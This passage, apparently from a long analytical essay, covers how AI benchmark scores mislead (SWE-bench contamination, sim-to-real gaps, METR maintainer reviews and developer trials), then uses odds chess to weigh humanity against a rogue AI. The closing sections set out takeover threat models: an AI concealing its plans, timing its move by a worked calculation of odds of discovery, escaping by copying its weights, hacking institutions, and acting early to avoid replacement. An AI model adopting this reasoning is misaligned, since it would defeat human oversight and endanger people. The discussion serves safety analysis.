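| After more training on tidy tasks instead | 100% | 30% | 86% | 51% |

Training on real work adds 30 points on messy tasks. This raises the test score by only 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, but raises success at work by 0.7 × 30 = 21 points. A buyer who chose between the two retrained systems by test score would pick the one that is 18 points worse at the job.

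If the buyer knows the mix of messy and tidy tasks at work, they can reweight the test results to match. Each messy task then counts 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times and each tidy one 0.375 times, which turns the original 78% into 48%. But this forecast depends heavily on the messy tasks, and a test of 100 tasks has only 20 of them. If the system solves 6 of those 20, the 95% interval for its true rate on messy tasks is 12% to 54%, so its success rate at work could be from about 35% to 65%.

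Reweighting can't correct for kinds of task missing from the test. Suppose a fifth of the real work involves settling requirements with a customer, and no test task has a customer in it. The weight for those tasks would be 0.2 divided by zero. The other four-fifths contribute 0.8 × 48% = 38%, so success at work lies between 38%, if every customer task fails, and 58%, if every one succeeds. Adding thousands more tidy and messy tasks to the test would not narrow that range.

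A standard theorem limits how much worse a program can do in a new setting. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered programs that sort inputs into two classes. A program's error rate in the new setting is at most the sum of

- its error rate in the old setting;
- a measure of how easily programs of that type could tell the two settings' inputs apart;
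- the lowest combined error that any single program of that type could achieve on both settings.

If these three terms are 10%, 25% and 5%, the error in the new setting is at most 40%, and it may be much lower. For very different settings, the sum can exceed 100%, in which case it puts no limit on the error. Developers can estimate the middle term from real inputs alone, but to estimate the last one they need some correct answers from the new setting. Training on real work helps because it brings the old setting closer to the new one.

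### Training on the test

A score can also rise because the system has trained on the test's own tasks, which researchers call contamination. This often happens by accident when the tasks are on the public web. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 programming problems taken from issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue's description and the code from before the fix, and it passes if the change it writes satisfies tests it can't see.

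OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5, which had the answers, questioned three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. In one case, Gemini did this when it was given only the problem's ID.

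GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that wasn't in the problem description. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later release had added this parameter. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much memory raised any model's total score, and GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by luck or good guesses.

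The benchmark also had a flaw that lowered scores. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that an older model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Usually the tests required one particular way of writing the fix or checked for things the description never mentioned. A model that had never seen the answers might therefore struggle to score above 84%, however good it was. With the best scores already near 81%, a further increase could easily come from remembered answers.

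We can treat contamination as another difference in the mix of tasks. Suppose a model has seen a fifth of the test problems, and it solves 95% of those and 60% of the rest. It scores 67% on the test, but a programmer who gives it new problems will see it solve 60% of them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. OpenAI later reported that pass rates on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it has since audited that benchmark too.

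### Training for the real setting

When a system is trained on real work, an older test will understate its improvement if the test contains few tasks of the kind the system practised. Leela's odds networks are an extreme case. Their training made them much better at giving odds, but testing them only at ordinary chess would not show that gain.

In robotics, developers can directly measure the gap between training and use. Real robots are slow and wear out, so developers often train control programs in simulation. Every simulator gets some details wrong, such as the friction of a fingertip, and a program trained in one fixed simulation may come to depend on those errors. Developers therefore randomly change friction, weights, delays and other properties between runs. The program has to learn movements that work across the whole range, which developers hope includes the real robot's conditions.

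OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) tested this method on a robot hand that had to turn a block to one requested position after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, got stuck or reached 50 successes in a row.

| Training | Test | Median successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Varied simulation | simulation | 50 |
| Varied simulation | real hand | 13 |
| Simulation without varied physics | real hand | 2 |
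| Simulation without any variation | real hand | 0 |

Varying the simulation let the hand work for a while, where otherwise it usually failed at once. But the program still controlled the real hand much worse than the simulated test predicted. Each program had only ten trials on the real hand, and the best program's results ranged from 1 to 50.

Developers can also combine simulation with practice on real robots. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained robots on real demonstrations with and without simulated ones. Adding simulated demonstrations improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38%, even when the simulation differed noticeably from reality. Real demonstrations show the program details that are wrong in the simulator, and simulated ones add variety that would take too long to collect on real robots.

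Researchers disagree about whether something similar would work for office jobs or scientific research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks, usually because the data don't exist. He doesn't think simulations can replace the missing data, partly because automated AI researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand.

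The robot hand is a partial counterexample to Reed's argument, since it learned a real skill without any real-world practice. But its developers could simulate the physics approximately, and anyone can check whether a block has reached the right position. Nobody has an equally good simulator of a customer who keeps changing their mind. Reed's argument therefore seems stronger for messy tasks than for tidy ones, so inferring progress on messy work from a test of tidy tasks would be risky.

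### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Software offers the best evidence on how test scores compare with real work. In most open-source projects, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer reviews it before merging it into the code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes as if they were ordinary pull requests. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes, nearly all of which had passed the automated tests.

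The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which changes came from AI, and accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would get 50%. Even after this correction, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated scores. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

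Reweighting can't correct this gap, because both measurements used the same tasks and differed only in the standard for success. Some of the rejected changes were only poorly styled, while others failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the program.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models lacked the ability to satisfy a maintainer. The comparison favoured the models in one respect, because the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to supply new tests with a change.

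METR also found that automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap may be growing, but five models aren't enough to tell.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizons are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. He quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: they are scored automatically, don't involve other agents, seldom limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. We agree that these differences make the horizons a poor guide to how long a job a model can do at work. But newer models generally did better with the maintainers as well as on the automated tests, so scores on tidy tasks do seem to be some evidence of performance on messier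 ones.

### Merged code in real projects

AI-written code seems to do much better in everyday use. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on 25,264 pull requests by AI agents between May and July 2025. Project members merged 81.2% of the pull requests handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several people.

These figures don't contradict METR's, because the 80% is a success rate for agents and developers together, on tasks the developers thought suitable. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent. The person who requested a change often approves it too, and can correct the code before merging it, while METR's maintainers judged each change as it stood. According to METR (2026), such data are plentiful and cover many kinds of task but suffer from selection effects.

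Even merged changes sometimes need fixes later. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The same agent wrote 69.6% of the fixes to its code, so later repairs may not take much human time. But people and agents may have worked on different kinds of change, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to code quality.

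### Trials with experienced developers

In principle, a randomised trial avoids the problem of developers using AI only where it suits them. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, which had led many people to expect a speedup.

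*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began that August. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The results point towards a speedup, though neither interval excludes zero (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
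| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the second set of results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the one it measured.

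A small number of missing tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose AI shortens four-fifths of a developer's normal work by 5% and the other fifth by 60%, saving 16% of the time overall. If the developer keeps the second group out of the trial, the trial measures 5%. Running the trial for longer wouldn't help, since those tasks would still be excluded.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis that tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers, estimated a speedup of 20%. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour large speedups, so the estimate is closer to a test of how much selection could matter than to a best guess. The data can't show what those assumptions should be, because the relevant tasks never entered the trial.

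### Research inside AI companies

OpenAI has published results for the tasks its own researchers give to AI agents. In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that these results show a large gap between benchmarks and real research. By his reading, the agents succeeded without human intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes and 80% of tasks that would take roughly 15 minutes.

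METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of METR's three-hour software tasks, which are 12 times as long. Naam also converts GPT-5.6 Sol's results on other benchmarks into a horizon of about four hours, or 16 times as long. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he acknowledges that the tasks aren't directly comparable.

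We think the gap is real, but its size is very uncertain. A small change in the success rate can change an 80% horizon a lot. If success falls by 3 points each time the length of a task doubles, counting another 9% of attempts as successes would make the horizon eight times as long. Small decisions about what counts as an intervention could have that effect. A researcher may step in because the agent is stuck, or because they have thought of a better experiment.

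In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which were probably messier than average, so the published success rates may be too high. OpenAI also reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

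Naam finds that July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year, while OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose. Both could be right if most of the improvement came on tasks where people helped. Researchers were also giving the agents longer and higher-level work, and the success rate at work can stay flat despite a large improvement if the tasks get harder. In another invented example, 60% of the tasks are tidy, and the agents solve 90% of those and 30% of the messy ones, or 66% overall. Later they solve half of the messy tasks, so researchers hand over more of them and only 40% of the tasks are tidy. The overall rate is still 66%.

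The evidence of faster progress at Anthropic comes mostly from tidier tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks at the company and found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

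Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public findings are compatible with Naam's, because a model can improve quickly on benchmarks and still need frequent help with research.

### What to ask about a score

It helps to know what a system trained on before using its test score as a forecast. The score is likely to be too high if the training was closer to the test than to the intended use, and too low if it was closer to the intended use.

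| System and test | Closeness of training to the test | Closeness of training to the intended use | Score as a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models on SWE-bench Verified, early 2026 | very close, including some of the same problems | similar code, but new problems and human reviewers | probably too high |
| OpenAI's robot hand, tested in simulation | very close | the simulation only approximates the real hand | too high |
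| Leela's queen-odds network, tested at ordinary chess | not close | very close, if it will give queen odds to people | too low |

Developers of language models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to check indirectly whether a model was trained on the test problems. One way is to write new problems after the model's training has ended and compare its scores on the new and old ones. If it solves 80% of 500 old problems and 65% of 100 equally difficult new ones, about 15 points of the old score probably come from familiarity, give or take 10. Making the new problems equally difficult is hard, but testing older models that weren't trained on either set can help show whether they are.

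To test an AI for its intended use, a company can give it a random sample of the company's recent tasks and have the usual reviewers judge the results. The sample should include tasks that staff would never have thought of giving to an AI and tasks they would refuse to do without one.

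## What does odds chess say about a conflict between people and a stronger AI?

According to titotal, his experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities across many fields) to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. He thought discussing the details of such a fight was pointless because "you just cannot expect to win ...".

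titotal answered that he can beat a grandmaster, and even Stockfish, if he starts with an extra queen. If people discovered a rogue AI early, they might have all the world's armies on their side while the AI still relied on them for electricity and servers. Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to find a perfect plan whatever it lacks. By the same reasoning, titotal points out, Stockfish should always have beaten him at queen odds. He also suggests that people might defeat a very intelligent rogue AI with the help of a less intelligent one that they can control.

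He didn't claim to know what advantage would be equivalent to a queen in a real conflict. He thought having 30% more people would be far too little, since generals have often won battles while outnumbered. He argued only that it isn't obvious the more intelligent side would win.

### What the odds networks changed

LessWrong users review older posts each year to decide which have held up. One reviewer voted against titotal's post, writing that the queen-odds bot had "severely undermined" its main empirical result. The reviewer also thought the post gave little argument for comparing chess with a real conflict. Another reviewer agreed that the post was incorrect but was fond of it because readers discussing it had foreseen that someone could build a much better odds player.

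The objection to the empirical result is sound. The lowest break-even rating that Leela's developers gave for the queen-odds bot was 2000. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 1100 would score about one point in 180 games against it. titotal might do better, since the bots tend to underperform against weak players, but he would be very unlikely to repeat his nine wins in ten.

His broader claim survives. Let h(P, O) be the smallest handicap that gives player P an even chance against opponent O. If B is the best possible opponent for P, then

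h(P, B) ≥ h(P, O) for every opponent O.

Games against a particular engine therefore give only a minimum for the advantage that P would need against the best possible opponent. In titotal's games that minimum was about two bishops, and the odds networks have since raised it above a queen. The rules also set a maximum. A lone king can't deliver checkmate, so even a perfect player can't win with only a king. Likewise, anyone who knows noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

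People have found it hard to guess where between these limits the threshold lies. In one LessWrong discussion, a commenter guessed that people would reliably beat a chess engine at queen odds even if someone spent trillions of dollars on training it. When another pointed out that a queen-odds bot already existed, the first conceded that he might not beat it himself, but said that top players could and that he could beat a god who gave him a queen and a knight. The other commenter offered to bet $20 that he couldn't win more than six games in ten against Leela at those odds.

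Top players can beat the queen-odds bot, though not always reliably. Restrepo (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, quotes Kaufman's report that the international master Levy Rozman won a five-game match against it by only 3–2. In the same month, Kaufman recalled that a decade earlier the best engine had been about even with ordinary grandmasters in blitz at knight odds. He wrote that suggesting queen odds would have seemed like a joke then, but the bots were now close to it. On the beginner's count of material, the handicap rose from 3 points to nearly 9. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that the bot could still improve moderately, for example by studying each opponent's past games and predicting that person's mistakes.

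Some critics consider it trivial that a large enough advantage always wins, because nobody disputes it. We partly agree, but it does refute the strong reading of Miles's comparison, that resources make no difference against a superior opponent. The history of odds chess supports a more modest reading, that people can't tell in advance whether their resources are enough. Forecasts were far off even though the rules of chess are completely known. But they were wrong in both directions. Most people surveyed before Smerdon's match overestimated the engine, expecting it to win easily.

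### How a real conflict differs from chess

In the Machine Ethics podcast interview *51. AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, Miles calls Stockfish a narrow AI because it can only play chess. A general AI wouldn't be confined to the game. Most of the other differences between odds chess and a real conflict also seem to favour the AI, but several depend on how early people notice the threat.

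| Difference | Odds chess | Real conflict | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | both players see the whole board | both sides can hide plans and abilities | probably the AI |
| Alliances | pieces never change sides | some people may help the AI, and other AIs may help people | uncertain |
| Gathering resources | players can only promote pawns | the AI may acquire money, computers and helpers before it acts | the AI |
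| Choosing when to begin | the game starts at the agreed handicap | the AI can wait, and people can act once they see a threat | the AI, unless people notice early |
| Time to think | players take turns | both sides act at once | the AI when events move fast |
| Practice against the opponent | people can lose dozens of games and try again | one defeat may be final | the AI |

titotal counts hidden information in favour of the more intelligent side. A reader of his post gave a reason to doubt that it always helps. However intelligent you are, you can't forecast the weather on a particular day a year from now, and a struggle for power may be nearly as unpredictable. A plan then needs a margin for error, and resources provide that margin. This seems to us a good argument against long, exact plans, but an AI could also revise its plans as it went along.

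Alliances matter because humanity isn't a single player. People may own an enormous number of computers and weapons, but an opponent can disable them or turn them against their owners by hacking the computers or deceiving the people in charge of the weapons. One commenter imagined a version of Stockfish that runs at full speed only while its king, queen, bishops and knights stand close together. An opponent could make it play worse by scattering or capturing those pieces. Governments are in a similar position because an AI could attack the institutions they use to make decisions. But the AI's helpers might betray it too, and titotal's controllable AI would be an ally for people.

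In a Hacker News discussion of titotal's post, one reader compared the present to a game in which humanity has all its pieces and the AI has only its king but gains another piece every hour. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that software can't survive without mines, chip factories, power stations and everything that keeps those running, which together would be at least the size of a large city, whereas two people in the middle of nowhere can keep the species going. This dependence gives an AI a strong reason to avoid open war until machines can do that work. Another reader replied that it protects people less against an AI that doesn't need to survive.

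### When would the conflict begin?

titotal's scenario depends on people catching the AI early, and this is where his critics have their best argument. A reader of titotal's post objected that a hostile AI wouldn't announce itself when it was weakest. Another commenter divided the possibilities into three. If people notice the problem while the AI is still confined to a laboratory, they can switch it off without any army. If it has already copied itself and found allies, armies may come too late. Military strength would decide the outcome only in a narrow range between these cases. Someone else thought that the range was wider, because current models interact with the public all day but have no access to their own weights, so escape would be difficult without being impossible.

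An AI that could win a conflict with people may still do better to wait. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it would have a 5% chance of winning now and a 60% chance in two years, but would certainly lose if people discovered its plans in the meantime. It should wait if its chance of staying undiscovered is more than 5/60, or one in twelve. In odds chess, the players agree on the handicap before the game. Here the AI would choose its own handicap by choosing when to act, and it would rarely choose one as large as a queen.

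An AI could still start a conflict at a bad time. A less capable AI might overestimate its position or fail to hide its intentions, and an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might act early despite poor odds. titotal's scenario is most plausible for systems like these. We can't infer from chess results how common they would be, because chess engines don't decide when to start a game.

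A chess engine has to wait for its opponent's move, but in a conflict an AI could act many times for each human decision. titotal remarks that it's hard to outthink a missile flying at 800 km/h towards your servers. But a missile at that speed takes 15 minutes to travel 200 km, and a 10-gigabit connection can carry a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes, so an AI of that size might escape if another computer could run it. Speed would help much less with building factories, because concrete would take just as long to set.

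In a real conflict, people would also lose one of the best resources they have in odds chess, the chance to try again. A strong player commenting on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* lost his first few games against the queen-odds bot and needed about 70 games to bring his score above 50%. Pelrine had another program's games to learn from before he beat KataGo. People could study earlier and weaker AIs, but those might not have the same weaknesses as the AI they faced.

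Titotal won nine of his ten games and lost one. Even that win rate would be dangerous if a single loss were fatal, because someone with an independent 90% chance of winning each game has only a 35% chance of winning ten in a row.

A blind spot in the AI wouldn't necessarily save people either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* points out that Stockfish misjudges fortresses a beginner can understand, yet it beats every human player. The post argues that an AI could likewise take control of the future while failing at some tasks people find easy. A blind spot helps the weaker side only if they can steer the contest towards it. Go players managed this against KataGo, but chess players can seldom force Stockfish into a fortress.

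### Would the AI have trained for this?

titotal's critics drew a lesson from the odds networks that goes beyond chess. Stockfish lost at queen odds partly because its developers had built it for level games, they argue, whereas an advanced AI would have trained in the real world and could reason about obstacles that it hadn't met before. At its strongest, the argument is that such an AI would never have been used to having a queen. It would start without an army or a factory, and would have learned to get things done through other people from the beginning.

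A stronger AI would also have a model of its human opponents. The odds networks needed programs that imitate human players, and language models learn by predicting what people write, including accounts of wars, frauds and negotiations. If the odds networks are a guide, the AI wouldn't need to practise the exact situation, because those networks can play well at handicaps they didn't train on.

The opposing argument is that the odds networks got so good by training on hundreds of thousands of games, and an AI could not get that much realistic practice for a conflict with humanity. Each game took almost no resources and ended with a clear result under the same rules. A practice attempt in the real world could expose the AI, and a simulated society would contain mistakes that the AI might learn to rely on. Even in chess, search-contempt helped much less against people than against a fixed test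 opponent.

General ability also did not make up for a lack of this practice. Leela was already far stronger than any human at ordinary chess when it scored only 30% against Navara at knight odds. On this view, an AI entering a conflict for the first time would resemble that version of Leela, or even Stockfish, more than an odds network. An AI that knows what people write may still not know how a government would respond to an unprecedented attack.

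We think the lack of practice seriously limits an AI's ability to plan a whole conflict, but limits its ability to do the parts much less. An AI can practise hacking in simulated networks, and it can get feedback on persuasion from ordinary conversations. It would then have to combine these skills correctly at the first attempt. People have never fought such an opponent, so the lack of practice hurts them too. But the AI seems to need the practice more if it starts with far fewer resources and can't recover from a mistake.

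Better experiments could change minds on both sides. Several readers of titotal's post suggested strategy games such as *StarCraft*, where players gather resources and can't see everything their opponent does. Researchers could cap the AI's actions per minute to separate good judgement from speed. To test the value of practice, they could give a general AI the rules of a new game with alliances and hidden information, start it with far fewer resources than its human opponents, and count only its first game against each group. If it won at large handicaps, people who expect lack of practice to hold an AI back should become less confident. If it won only after thousands of games, the comparison with the odds networks would look much weaker.

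Miles and titotal disagree about how quickly the advantage people need grows as the opponent becomes more capable. To test this, researchers could train a series of increasingly strong AIs specifically to play at a disadvantage, and measure the largest handicap each could overcome against the same people. The results would support titotal's position if the handicap soon levelled off in several quite different games, and Miles's if it kept growing until the AI had almost nothing left. Neither result would show how large an advantage people would have when a real conflict began.
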